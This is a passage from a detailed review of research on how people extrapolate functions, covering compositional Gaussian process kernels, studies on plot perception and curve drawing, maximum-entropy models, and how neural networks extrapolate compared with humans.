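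### Chains of choices

Schulz and colleagues then used a method that runs a chain of choices within one person. On each trial, the person chooses between the continuation they last accepted and a new one, picked at random from the 14 kernels' predictions and shown beside it. Suppose someone finds A three times as plausible as B and chooses in that ratio. They switch from B to A three times in four when A is offered, and from A to B one time in four when B is offered. Switches in both directions are equally frequent when the chain spends three times as long at A as at B, so the time spent at each continuation measures how plausible the person finds it.

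In this experiment the curve stayed on the screen, whereas the 2007 chains of learners gradually lost the original data. The method therefore samples what people expect after seeing the data, although the abstract describes the results as samples from people's prior.

Fifty-one people did 30 trials on each of eight curves from the grammar. In the last five trials, how often they accepted each kernel's continuation correlated at 0.91 with a score based on that kernel's marginal likelihood. Another 51 people did the same with unlabeled real data on airline passengers, carbon dioxide, Google searches for the band Wham!, and gym memberships. The correlation was 0.83, and for the airline and carbon dioxide data, people settled on structures like the ones Duvenaud's program had found.

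Thirty trials is short for a chain with 14 options, since each option comes up only about twice. The chains show that people can tell one composition from another, but not that they prefer compositions to other kinds of pattern, because every option came from the grammar.

### Drawing the curve

Choosing between pictures is easier than producing one, so 36 people drew curves through clouds of 100 to 200 noisy points, 50 times each. The plots had two empty regions, one inside the data and one beyond them. Schulz and colleagues measured the average distance between each drawing and each kernel's prediction:

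| Distance from people's drawings | Compositional | RBF | Spectral mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 58.3 | 55.8 | 87.0 |
| Extrapolation | 83.9 | 97.9 | 110.5 |

For interpolation, the smooth RBF kernel matched people as well as the grammar did. For extrapolation, the grammar was modestly closer to people, by roughly 0.17 standard deviations compared with the RBF kernel and 0.33 compared with the spectral mixture, as implied by the reported t values. These curves also came from the grammar.

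### Predictability, memory and counting dots

If people store a curve as a few parts, a curve built from such parts should also seem more predictable. Fifty people rated 40 curves, half from the grammar and half from a spectral mixture. The researchers had matched the two sets on measures such as how evenly their variation spreads across frequencies. Each plot showed between 50 and 100 points, and people rated from 0 to 100 how well they could predict another point. They rated the compositional curves about 0.7 standard deviations higher, and also favoured them by about 0.6 standard deviations when comparing two curves directly. The gap widened slightly as the number of points grew.

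Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Compositional inductive biases in function learning*, repeated the argument with more tasks, some of which didn't ask for a prediction at all. Schulz (2018), in *Précis for "Towards a unifying theory of generalization"*, describes them:

- In the memory task, people saw several curves in a row and then had to say whether a test curve had been among them. They remembered compositional curves better.
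- In another task, the researchers swapped some of a curve's points, and people noticed the change more easily if the curve was compositional.
- When people estimated how many dots lay along a curve, they guessed too low, and more so for compositional curves. Schulz's explanation is that people see dots in a structure as parts of one whole.
- In a standard function-learning task, with one input at a time and feedback, people learned compositional functions more easily. A compositional model also described their interpolations and extrapolations best.

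The preference appeared across such different tasks that it is unlikely to come from the design of any one experiment. But the tasks are not fully independent tests, because they compared the same two kinds of curve, and any other difference between those curves could have affected every result.

### Experimenters chose the parts

Schulz and colleagues picked linear and periodic kernels partly because earlier experiments had shown that people favour such functions. They call their grammar "probably too simple", and it leaves out functions that people handle. No kernel may appear twice, so the grammar can't multiply the linear kernel by itself. With θ₁ = 0, that product would be (xx′)², the kernel of the curves y = bx². The grammar therefore has no specific structure for the hump from the 1997 experiment, though Lucas and colleagues had included a quadratic kernel. It can probably only treat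 the hump as a smooth function, and the continuation then drifts back to the average.

The 2016 paper introduces composition with the example of a function made of straight segments that join at change-points, but the grammar has no operation that switches from one function to another. Duvenaud and colleagues had a similar problem with records of the sun's output, which barely varied from 1645 to 1715. None of the kernels in their search could represent that flat period compactly.

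Familiarity is another possible explanation. People often see trends and seasonal patterns in news charts but rarely see random draws from a spectral mixture, so they might remember the familiar curves better without breaking them into parts.

### Composition or persistence

Linear and periodic kernels never fade, so a line or repeating wave that fits the data continues at full strength at any distance. A fitted spectral mixture's prediction returns to the average. Someone who expected visible patterns to continue would therefore reject the spectral mixture's prediction, whether or not they saw the curve as a combination of simpler functions. Wilson and colleagues had already suspected that people expect long-range correlations, and their estimates involved no grammar.

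The chain experiments are the best evidence against this alternative. Most of the 14 kernels include a line or a wave that doesn't fade, so a general preference for patterns that persist can't explain why people favored the particular combination that matched the data. But a person could expect a rising wave to keep rising and oscillating without representing it as a line plus a wave.

In *Communicating Compositional Patterns* (Schulz, Quiroga and Gershman, 2020), 31 people looked at a curve for ten seconds and then described it in words for a stranger. Another 49 people redrew curves from the descriptions, and 104 more rated how closely the drawings resembled the originals. Drawings of compositional curves, which are built from simpler functions, were more accurate than drawings of the other curves, by 0.34 standard deviations on absolute error and 0.43 on a measure that allows for shifts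 and changes of scale. Their average rating was 39.6 out of 100, compared with 33.3 for the others. People described compositional curves with words such as "mountain", "valley" and "repeat", and the others with directions such as "starts", "top" and "bottom".

The researchers then checked whether a single feature, such as a trend, explained the advantage. The advantage remained after they controlled for how well the linear, periodic or RBF kernel alone fitted each curve. They also had 51 people redraw curves from memory, and the grammar still helped to predict which curves were hard to communicate after they controlled for how hard each was to remember. These results weaken the case for persistence as the explanation, but the researchers controlled for the three kernels one at a time, so a preference for any pattern that persists, whether line or wave, could still have contributed.

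The game used a small set of curves from the 2017 work, and the drawers saw descriptions by only seven people, chosen because two judges had rated their descriptions highly. Schulz, Quiroga and Gershman also concede that compositional and non-compositional patterns are hard to separate clearly, because either model can capture almost any curve with enough data. Every model in these comparisons was a Gaussian process, and *Maximum Entropy Function Learning* reports effects in people's extrapolations that existing Gaussian process models can't explain.

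### Combining what people have just learned

These experiments relied on what people already knew about lines and waves. A stronger test is to teach people the component functions first. In *Compositional generalization in multi-armed bandits*, Saanum, Schulz and Speekenbrink did this with a task in which people repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards. Those who had learned simple reward patterns combined them to predict rewards in new, more complex settings, so they earned more early on and explored less.

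*Compositional* can also mean applying one function to the output of another. *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (2024) tested this with functions that change a picture. After learning each function separately, people accurately predicted the result of applying two in a row, in either order. This supports the idea that people have a general ability to combine functions, but it isn't direct evidence about sums and products of kernels.

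### Children and growing waves

Multiplying a line by a wave produces a wave whose swings change steadily in size. Asking people to continue such a curve shows whether they combine the two functions or only repeat the last cycle, because repetition keeps the swings the same size. Ciccione, Lubineau and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children's drawings*, gave these curves to 43 kindergarteners (aged about five and a half) and 39 first graders (about six and a half) in Paris. The children traced each curve and then continued it across the empty half of the page.

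More than nine in ten continuations of a wave or zigzag correctly went up and down. Fewer children reproduced the change in size. Both age groups continued shrinking waves with shrinking swings, and growing zigzags with growing swings. When they continued growing smooth waves, the growth was too small to be reliable. However, children also tended to shrink waves of constant size, and their continuations of growing waves were larger than their continuations of constant ones. About 40 per cent of the younger children and 44 per cent of the older ones reproduced all three properties: the oscillation, the shape of each cycle and the change in size. Ciccione and colleagues take this as a sign that composition develops early. But a child could also continue a growing zigzag by extending one straight line through the peaks and another through the troughs, which applies EXAM's rule twice.

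In a second experiment, other children picked one of six continuations, so drawing skill didn't matter. The younger children chose a changing size 20 per cent of the time when the sample changed in size and 12 per cent when it didn't. For the older children, the figures were 24 and 9 per cent. But for a wave with shrinking swings, both groups mostly chose swings of constant size, which the experimenters counted as wrong.

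## 2018 to 2024: plotted curves and the limits of the Gaussian process account

The children in Paris saw each curve whole, whereas the students in 1997 saw one pair of bars at a time. People who see single pairs strongly favour straight lines when they extrapolate, while people looking at a plot often continue waves and sawteeth. They may bring different expectations to the two tasks, or they may bring the same expectations but forget most of the data when they see it one pair at a time.

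### One point at a time or all at once

León Villagrá and colleagues designed their online experiment to separate these explanations. Besides the bars and the plot whose points stayed on the screen, they added a plot on which each point vanished once the participant had placed it correctly. Each participant learned one of three functions, with the inputs in increasing order. On scales from 0 to 1, the functions were a line, y = 0.7x + 0.2, a quadratic, y = 0.7x² + 0.18, and a wave, y = 0.5 − 0.3 cos(5πx).

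The average extrapolation error was 0.10 when the points stayed visible, 0.19 when they vanished, and 0.19 with bars. In a regression, keeping the data in view lowered the error by 0.08, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.04 to 0.13. Using a plot instead of bars made almost no difference. People who had to remember the line also tended to answer as if the rule were y = x, the line that people in the 2007 chains settled on.

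Memory therefore explains much of the difference between the two kinds of experiment. But in Said and Fischer's study of bacteria, people who could see all the earlier numbers on one page did no better than the rest. Perhaps people need to see all the data plotted at once, though the two studies used different functions and procedures.

León Villagrá and colleagues then tried to explain the extrapolations with the 2015 Gaussian process prior, to which they added a periodic kernel with a very low weight. One version of the model learned from all 40 training points, and the other from only the last five, as a crude stand-in for poor memory. For each person, they checked which version made the extrapolations more likely. If the account is right, people who could see the data should match the 40-point version and the others the five-point version:

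| Function | Could see the data, matched the 40-point version | Had to remember, matched the five-point version |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 60% | 62% |
| Quadratic | 23% | 73% |
| Wave | 94% | 22% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model does modestly well on the line and fails once on each of the other functions. The training part of the quadratic was nearly straight, and the 40-point version continued it as a line, but people who could see that part predicted a steeper upward curve. On the wave, the five-point version predicted a rising line, but many people who relied on memory gave answers that went up and down. León Villagrá and colleagues suggest that people remember the general shape of a function better than its details. Someone can remember that the points went up and down without remembering where any of them were, and a model that either keeps a point exactly or loses it can't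 represent that.

### Fitting a line by eye

Plots also introduce errors of their own. Dehaene (2025), in *La perception des graphiques*, describes 2021 experiments in which Ciccione and Dehaene asked people to judge the slope of a noisy scatterplot, or to place a dot where the trend would continue. People's answers were closer to the principal axis of the points, which minimises perpendicular distances, than to the least-squares line a statistician would normally use, which minimises vertical distances. Fitting the principal axis is known as Deming regression, and it gives a steeper line.

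The least-squares line and the principal axis can differ greatly. Suppose the rule is y = 0.5x, the inputs have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.75. With enough points, least squares finds the slope of 0.5, but the principal axis has a slope of 1. The principal axis also depends on how the plot is drawn, and stretching the vertical scale to twice its height changes the slope to 1.65 in the original units. A network that receives only numbers is not shown a plot. Gaussian process models of function learning put all the noise in the outputs, so with plenty of data they agree with least squares.

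Ciccione and Dehaene also tested curves. People placed the dot after a line, a line with a bend, a quadratic or a sine wave, all with the same slope at the last visible point. They adapted their answers to the type of function, whereas someone who only continued the final slope, as EXAM does, would have answered the same way every time. A Bayesian observer that picked the most likely of these functions could model their behaviour, and it fitted better with perpendicular distances to the curve than with vertical ones. But the experimenters had given the observer the list of functions in the experiment.

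How well people extrapolate quadratics and exponentials is less clear. Dehaene lists both among the curves that adults understand, whereas Ciccione, in a summary of a talk, calls them the notable exception to people's ability to extrapolate non-linear patterns. Noise may explain some of the disagreement. In a study of 521 people by Ciccione and colleagues, people correctly perceived exponential growth when the points had no noise, and Dehaene suggests that with noise they mistake an exponential for a quadratic. The children in Paris drew quadratics and exponentials almost identically.

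People are also poor at ignoring stray points. In another of Dehaene's examples, each plot had 18 dots, and up to four of them came from a line with a different slope. People who didn't know this let the strays pull their line as far as they would pull a Deming regression line. Ciccione (2022) reports that adults remained biased even when told to reject the outliers. Lucas and colleagues had suggested that the 2007 chains were fast partly because people may dismiss some points as flukes. These results count against that, although the people in those chains saw bars instead of dots.

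Reading a trend from a plot seems to need little schooling. In *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked people whether scatterplots went up or down, a task that requires no extrapolation. The answers of 3,943 adults tested online followed the t statistic that a statistician would calculate. So did those of 27 six-year-olds and of 87 Himba people in Namibia, who had little or no schooling, though the Himba were much less sensitive to the trend.

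### Drawing through noisy points

Little and Shiffrin (2009), in *Simplicity Bias in the Estimation of Causal Functions*, used plots to measure people's prior without the effects of memory. Five graduate students each saw 108 noisy scatterplots of 6, 16 or 52 points and marked where they thought the true function lay at 15 positions. The functions included polynomials up to the fifth degree, sines, tangents and exponentials. From each student's answers, Little and Shiffrin estimated a prior over polynomial degrees. All five priors favoured low degrees, with the most weight on sloping lines for three students and on horizontal lines for the other two. The preference was reasonable, because a statistical analysis of the same noisy points also often selected simple functions.

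Little, Shiffrin and Laham (2024) found more variety in a larger study, *Function estimation*. They gave 180 psychology students in Melbourne 24 scatterplots on paper, with 6 or 24 points each, and asked them to draw the function that had produced the data. Some drew smooth curves through the general trend, while others drew lines that followed each local rise and fall. The researchers fitted an RBF kernel to each drawing and used its length-scale to measure smoothness. The correlation between students' length-scales on any two plots averaged 0.23, so the differences between people were consistent but weak. The length-scale separated straight lines from other drawings, but it barely distinguished parabolas from lines that closely followed the points.

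Students followed the points more closely when there were only 6 than when there were 24. A learner with a strong prior for lines should do the opposite, because a few noisy points give it little reason to abandon a line. People seem to default to a line when they only partly remember their data, but tend to connect the points when they can see a few of them. But the drawings in both studies mostly cover the same region as the data. Little and Shiffrin included only a small extrapolation region and planned to enlarge it.

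### Predicting from the last few values

*Maximum Entropy Function Learning* (Segert and Cohen, 2022) proposed a model of extrapolation that doesn't start from a prior over functions. The model is based on Jaynes's 1957 principle that a learner should adopt the highest-entropy probability distribution that agrees with the observations, since it assumes the least beyond them. For someone who knows only that a die has six faces, that distribution gives each face a probability of one sixth.

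For a curve, Segert and Cohen take the observations to be how strongly outputs a given number of steps apart vary together, for every distance up to L steps. By a theorem of Burg's from 1967, the distribution with the highest entropy is then

Yᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼYᵢ₋ⱼ + εᵢ, for j = 1 to L.

Each output is a weighted sum of the L outputs before it, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The learner finds the weights by regression on the visible curve, predicts the next output, adds that prediction to the sequence and repeats.

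With L = 2, the outputs 2, 4, 6, 8 give the weights 2 and −1, so the next outputs are 2 × 8 − 6 = 10 and 2 × 10 − 8 = 12. The outputs 0, 1, 0, −1 give the weights 0 and −1, and the continuation repeats the same wave for ever. EXAM could manage only the first of these. The short window differs from the five remembered points in León Villagrá's model, because the learner uses the whole visible curve to find the weights and needs the last L values only to apply them. (Segert and Cohen later built a similar window into a transformer.)

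### Two experiments on rough and typical curves

In both experiments, people saw 100 points of a curve and chose the best continuation from several, each 100 points long. Segert and Cohen compared the participants' choices with those of two simulated agents.

- **The GP agent** knew the exact kernel that had produced the curve. It scored each continuation by its probability density given the visible part, and chose in proportion to that density raised to a power γ, fitted to each person.
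- **The maximum-entropy agent** fitted the weights and σ to the visible part. It then predicted each point of a continuation from the L points before it, and compared the mean and spread of its errors with the expected 0 and σ. It favoured the continuation with the closest match, so errors that were too small counted against a continuation as well as errors that were too large. Both L and γ varied between people.

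The first experiment tested roughness. The curves came from a Matérn kernel, which has a parameter ν that makes curves jagged when it is small and smooth when it is large. Segert and Cohen made 15 curves at each of three levels of ν, and each curve had one continuation at each level. They recruited 52 people, of whom 43 passed the attention checks. These people chose the continuation whose roughness matched the curve on 79 per cent of trials. The table shows how often people and the agents chose the matching one, if each agent always takes its top option:

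| Visible curve | People | Maximum entropy, L = 5 | Maximum entropy, L = 40 | GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough (ν = 0.25) | 77% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium (ν = 1) | 70% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Smooth (ν = 4) | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The GP agent always chose a continuation smoother than the curve, unless the curve was already as smooth as possible. A clustering algorithm put 34 people in a group that nearly always matched the curve's roughness and nine in a group that chose smoother continuations. The maximum-entropy agent can imitate the first group with a small L and the second with a large L. A large L leads to smoother choices because the agent overfits. With L = 40, it has 60 points to predict and 40 weights to adjust, so the variance of its errors on the visible curve is roughly a third of the true noise variance. Smooth continuations then seem to have the right amount of noise.

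The maximum-entropy model had an average log-likelihood of −0.502 per choice, compared with −0.729 for the GP and −1.099 for guessing. It fitted 41 of the 43 people better than the GP did, and 35 of them after a penalty for its extra parameter.

In the second experiment, the curves came from an RBF kernel and people chose between two continuations of each. One was the most probable curve, which soon returns to the average and goes flat. The other was a random sample from the same posterior distribution, which keeps wandering up and down. The 52 people who remained after exclusions chose the sample on 74.9 per cent of trials, and a majority chose it for 47 of the 50 curves. Individual rates ranged from 38 to 100 per cent.

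The GP agent can't reproduce this with any γ, because the most probable curve has the highest density by definition. At best it fits about as well as guessing, with a log-likelihood of −0.692 against −0.693. The maximum-entropy model scored −0.450 and fitted all 52 people better, though only 41 after the penalty.

### Whether the prior or the scoring rule failed

Segert and Cohen conclude that existing Gaussian process models can't account for these choices. That is true of the agent they tested, but that agent combines a belief about curves with a rule for choosing between them. The rule looks like the weaker part.

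Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but anyone asked which of two sequences came from the coin would rightly choose one with about 60 heads instead, even if they knew the coin's bias. Similarly, a curve of 100 points drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution typically has a density about e⁵⁰ times lower than the peak. The GP agent chooses the peak because it scores curves by density, even though a real continuation would almost never look like that.

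A different rule could keep the GP's predictive distribution but judge a continuation by whether it lies about as far from the predicted curve as samples from that distribution usually do. In the first experiment, this rule should reject continuations that are too smooth as well as those that are too rough. In the second, it would reject the flat curve every time. Segert and Cohen used a rule of this kind for their own maximum-entropy agent but not for the GP agent. The maximum-entropy agent's predictive distribution is also a Gaussian process, because each value is a weighted sum of earlier Gaussian values plus Gaussian noise. If that agent had scored continuations by density, it would almost certainly have favoured the flat curve too.

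They consider whether a GP with a different, "human" kernel might fit the data. They argue that such a kernel would have to put most of its probability on rougher curves, unlike the kernels earlier researchers proposed for people, because even the true kernel favours curves that are too smooth. But this holds only if people choose curves by their probability density. Wilson and colleagues had assumed that each person's continuation is a sample from the posterior, and someone who thinks of continuations as samples would find the wandering curve natural.

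In *Bayesian regression explains how human participants handle parameter uncertainty*, Jegminat, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2019) studied how people turn beliefs into predictions by having them extrapolate a parabola from four noisy points on a screen. The researchers compared ways the strength of a belief might affect a prediction, from not at all to completely, and found that people take into account how sure they are.

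The instructions matter too, because the "best completion" of a curve could mean the most accurate forecast or the most realistic picture. Participants made 45 choices in an average of 4.5 minutes, so many may simply have matched the texture of the lines. The flat curve is better for accuracy at each point because it minimises the expected squared error. A network trained to minimise squared error would therefore tend to produce the curve that people rejected three times out of four. Whether that is the intended extrapolation depends on whether the goal is a forecast or a plausible curve.

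Segert and Cohen acknowledge that the maximum-entropy model doesn't explain how people interpolate, needs equally spaced points, and has no settled way of expressing uncertainty. They tested it only on random curves from two kinds of kernel, with no lines, humps or repeating waves. The model isn't biased toward rising lines, so it can't explain why the 2007 chains settled on them.

It also cannot determine the next output from very little data. The outputs 2, 4 and 6 give only one equation for two weights. The weights 2 and −1 satisfy it and predict 8 as the next output, but 1.5 and 0 also satisfy it and predict 9, and 0 and 3 satisfy it and predict 12. To choose among these, the learner needs an inductive bias about the weights.

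## 2021 to 2026: networks trained from scratch on functions that people extrapolate

A neural network's default extrapolation depends partly on its type of unit, and with one input and one layer of hidden units it is fairly easy to see how. If hidden unit j multiplies the input by wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ and applies a fixed function φ, the network's output is

f(x) = c + Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼx + bⱼ).

### Straight lines and plateaus

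In a ReLU network, φ replaces negative totals with zero, so each unit contributes a line with one bend, at x = −bⱼ/wⱼ. The output can change slope only at these bends, so it is a straight line beyond the outermost one. In a tanh network, φ is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Far from the data, every unit levels off and the output approaches a constant. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proved both results, as *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds* (2024) recounts.

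Knowing how a network behaves at infinity doesn't help much with an experiment whose scale ends at 100, so it matters how soon the network's predictions become linear. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured this by training ReLU networks on curved functions and fitting straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, so the predictions became linear almost immediately. The networks extrapolated linear functions well but not quadratics, cosines or square roots.

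Many newer networks use smoother units such as GELU, which grows in a straight line on one side and goes to zero on the other. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) found that a GELU network kept growing on both sides, presumably because some of its units grew in each direction.

The hump from the 1997 experiment, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, is an example of what this could mean on a task people have done. The network figures in this table are calculated from the formula above, not measured on a trained network.

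| | Answer at an input of 99 |
|---|---|
| True function | 10 |
| Average of the students who extrapolated on both sides | 81 |
| ReLU network, last bend at 70 | 80 |
| ReLU network, last bend at 60 | 106 |
| Tanh network, level from 70 onwards | 177 |
| Tanh network, two broad units | 74 |

The first ReLU network continues the hump's slope at the edge of the training range. If its last bend lies at 60, a single straight piece must cover everything from 60 to 70. The best such piece stays within 1.4 units of the hump, so another bend would reduce the training error only slightly. But the piece is less steep than a line that continues the hump's slope at 70, and it is 26 units higher than that line at 99.

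The tanh networks' answers vary even more. Two nearly identical tanh units with opposite signs can produce the curve −90 + 300 sech²((x − 50)/60), which stays within 2.5 units of the hump across the training range but levels off only at −90, far beyond the end of the scale. A tanh network's extrapolations can therefore be close to the students' or far from them, depending on weights that the training data barely restrict.

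The ReLU network that continues the edge slope also shares EXAM's weakness at low inputs, where its answers are higher than the students'.

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports that four-layer ReLU networks had much smaller extrapolation errors for straight lines than for quadratics and cubics. A network that continued the hump as most students did would also have had large errors.

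The default extrapolations differ most from what people can do when the function is a wave. In the 2020 work on periodic functions, ReLU and tanh networks trained on sin(x) both fitted the training points, but neither continued the wave. They fail in the same ways as the two 1997 models. A ReLU network extrapolates in a straight line, like EXAM, and a tanh network goes flat, like ALM, which is itself a small network.

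The remedy in that work was a new unit called Snake, φ(x) = x + sin²(βx), which includes a periodic term. A Snake network continued sin(x) at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong amplitude. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), however, Snake networks often increased the frequency instead of finding the right one. When training could adjust β, they failed to learn even the Snake function itself.

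Xu and colleagues found more generally that a network extrapolates well when its units resemble the target function. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratics, but four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers raise the input to higher powers. Another design, EQL, puts several functions in the same layer and learns how to weight them, rather like the 2005 rule models that had a unit for each rule. In all these cases the engineer has to choose the right kind of function beforehand, as Lucas and colleagues did when they picked their kernels.

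### The kernel of a very wide network

Suppose a network has a very large number of hidden units and independent random starting weights. Its output at any input is then a sum of many small independent terms. The outputs at any set of inputs are therefore jointly Gaussian, or very nearly so, and the untrained network is a Gaussian process. Apart from a scale factor, its kernel is the average product of one unit's outputs at two inputs:

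k(x, x′) = E[φ(wx + b)φ(wx′ + b)].

The type of unit and the distribution of the starting weights fix this kernel before any data arrive. For ReLU units, with w and b drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average works out as

k(x, x′) = √((1 + x²)(1 + x′²)) · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π,

where θ is the angle between the points (x, 1) and (x′, 1) as seen from the origin.

When both inputs are large and positive, θ is close to zero and the formula is approximately (1 + xx′)/2, half the kernel that produces straight lines. It gives 60.5 for inputs of 10 and 12, where the line kernel gives 121, and 0.04 for inputs of 10 and −12, where the line kernel gives −119. So the wide ReLU network favors functions that are close to a straight line on each side of zero, but examples on one side have almost no influence on its predictions for the other.

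For example, when fitted to the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2), this kernel predicts 3.97 at an input of 4, nearly the same as the line kernel's 4. At −4, it predicts −0.31, while the line kernel predicts −4.

This asymmetry helps explain a condition in Xu and colleagues' theorems. A wide ReLU network is sure to learn a linear function everywhere only if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin, which with one input variable means both sides of zero. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some dimensions of the training inputs had only one sign. The 1997 training inputs, 30 to 70, are all positive. A researcher might shift the scale so that 50 became zero before training a network on them, and that shift alone could change the extrapolation.

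The kernel above belongs to a network whose hidden weights keep their starting values. If gradient descent changes all the weights, a sufficiently wide network still makes the same predictions as a fixed kernel, in this case the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues described in 2018. Xu and colleagues used this kernel to prove that a two-layer ReLU network's slope approaches a constant outside the data, and that the difference between the two shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin.

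One can therefore compare a network's kernel with a human one. Both favour nearly straight continuations. But a Gaussian process with a mean of zero makes any function as probable as the same function flipped upside down, so the network doesn't share people's preference for rising lines. The wide network's kernel is also fixed, whereas people extrapolated differently after practising on ten functions.

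Wilson and colleagues had suggested applying their method for estimating human kernels to a deep network's predictions. Li and colleagues did something similar with networks of ordinary size, because a kernel derived for infinitely wide networks may not describe them well. They used the estimated kernels to find which training points influenced a network most and to predict which designs would generalise well on a dataset. They did not compare these kernels with human ones, and comparing the published estimates would not be a fair test because the networks were trained on different curves from those used in the human experiments.

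### An encoder that learns from distorted curves

All of these networks start with no experience of other curves, but people have seen a great many. Segert and Cohen (2021, published in 2022) gave an encoder some of that experience by training it on 500,000 curves of 100 points each. They drew half of the curves from a spectral mixture kernel and half from 13 kernels in the grammar that Schulz and colleagues had used.

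The encoder turns a curve into 128 numbers. For each curve, Segert and Cohen made two distorted copies, and training made the numbers for the two copies more similar and the numbers for different curves less similar. The distortions flipped a copy upside down half of the time, stretched it unevenly sideways, smoothed it and rescaled its height. The idea came from a theory that the visual system ignores small distortions like these. As a side effect, flipping pairs a rising line with a falling one half of the time, which trains the encoder to treat them alike, although people clearly don't.

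Segert and Cohen then froze the encoder and trained simple add-ons for three tasks. They compared it with three networks designed for time series, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, and the raw curve with no encoder. With the most training data for the add-ons, the results were:

| | Their encoder | Best rival network | Raw curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the kernel behind a curve (chance 7%) | 76% | 63% | 14% |
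| Choosing between two continuations (chance 50%) | 81% | 74% | 57% |
| Correlation of its own continuation with the true one | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.29 |

For the last task, the add-on was given 80 points and produced the other 20. It first predicted the kernel from the encoder's 128 numbers, then applied a forecasting formula fitted to that kernel, in which each value is a weighted sum of the 20 before it. One formula for all kernels reached a correlation of only 0.19, while an ideal learner given the true kernel reached 0.84. Predicting the kernel helped a great deal, but only with enough data to fit the formulas. When they were fitted to only one curve per kernel, the encoder's continuations correlated better with the truth than the single formula's (0.30 against 0.18) but were further from it on average.

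Segert and Cohen tested no people, but they compared the models with the published choices from Schulz and colleagues' experiments, in which people favoured compositional continuations even for curves that came from a spectral mixture. Segert and Cohen measured this bias as accuracy on compositional curves minus accuracy on spectral mixture curves. The gap was at least 39 points for people, 19 for their encoder and 13 for the next model. With equal numbers of both types of curve, that means the encoder chose the compositional continuation about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for people. The encoder was trained on equal numbers of both types, so its bias didn't come from seeing more of one.

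### A transformer that sees differences

In 2023 Segert and Cohen made two changes to a standard transformer, which takes a set of input–output pairs and predicts the output at the next input. They borrowed both changes from models of human cognition.

The first shows the network only the differences between outputs, not the outputs themselves. The network predicts how far the next output will be from each earlier one, and adding the earlier outputs back gives a set of estimates. Suppose the visible outputs are 2, 4 and 6, and the network predicts differences of 6.3, 4.1 and 1.9. The estimates are then 8.3, 8.1 and 7.9, and the answer is their median, 8.1. Their spread gives a measure of uncertainty without any further predictions. Because the network's input doesn't include how far an output is from zero, adding 100 to every visible output adds 100 to the answer, and the network can't reproduce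 people's pull towards the origin.

The second change is a window that makes the network give less weight to pairs of points that are farther apart. Training sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The window is a softer version of the short memory in their maximum-entropy model.

Each version trained on 320,000 noisy curves of 20 points, a third of them straight lines, a third sine waves and a third smooth random curves from an RBF kernel. Segert and Cohen then had each one continue 2,500 new curves for ten more points:

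| Mean squared error | Lines | Sine waves | Random curves | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.109 | 0.213 | 1.501 | 0.545 |
| With window | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.810 | 0.415 |
| With differences | 0.073 | 0.163 | 1.109 | 0.401 |
| With both | 0.069 | 0.085 | 1.063 | 0.365 |

The random curves dominate the overall figure, and no learner could do very well on them. An ideal forecaster that knew the kernel would have an average uncertainty of 0.80, and so a mean squared error of at least 0.64. The version with only the window came fairly close to that. But adding the window more than tripled the error on lines and made lines much harder than waves, the reverse of the human order, as Segert and Cohen point out. The version with both changes did best overall and only slightly better on lines than on waves.

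This study used no human data to train or score the networks. It scored them against the true function, and the test curves came from the same three families as the training curves. The lines were as likely to fall as to rise, so nothing in them would teach the networks the human preference for rising lines. The results show that ideas from cognitive models can make a transformer more accurate on curves that people find easy. Testing whether its continuations resemble people's would require asking people to continue the same 20 points.

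### Rules instead of curves

Direct comparisons of people and networks on the same task have mostly involved learning rules. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 87 people sort pictures of eight bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, and a rule about one feature sorted most but not all of them correctly. A network with 20 hidden ReLU units learned the same classifications from scratch.

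People and networks both first learned the bees that fitted the simple rule. The researchers also measured how complex the answers were by counting, for each bee, how many single-feature changes would alter the answer. Giving every bee the same answer scores 0, and a one-feature rule scores 1. This score rose during training for both people and networks. Afterwards, 20 people who had learned the full classification saw bees with one feature hidden, and those who had relied on a feature early in training tended to rely on it again. The paper reports this last test only for people.

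A larger follow-up by Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, trained a separate network on the exact sequence of trials that each of 207 people had seen. Six of eight bugs followed a one-feature rule and two were exceptions. People saw the exceptions introduced gradually, mixed in throughout, or frequent at first and then withdrawn. The table shows how many had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the final test:

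| Order of exceptions | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced gradually | 65% | 51% |
| Mixed in throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Withdrawn gradually | 19% | 29% |

The training orders rank the same way for people and networks. This is partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to match people's average accuracy. But introducing exceptions gradually helped the networks in 34 of the 35 settings the researchers tried. It slightly reduced the networks' accuracy on the rule, whereas people improved on both the rule and the exceptions.

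In a second experiment, 1,027 people first practised on other bugs, some with a one-feature rule and others with a rule that needed two features. The gradual order then helped the one-feature group more, and the same happened with networks. This difference disappeared in networks whose hidden layer the researchers had frozen at its starting weights. Such networks have a fixed kernel, so a fixed kernel can't reproduce the way people carry over what they practised.

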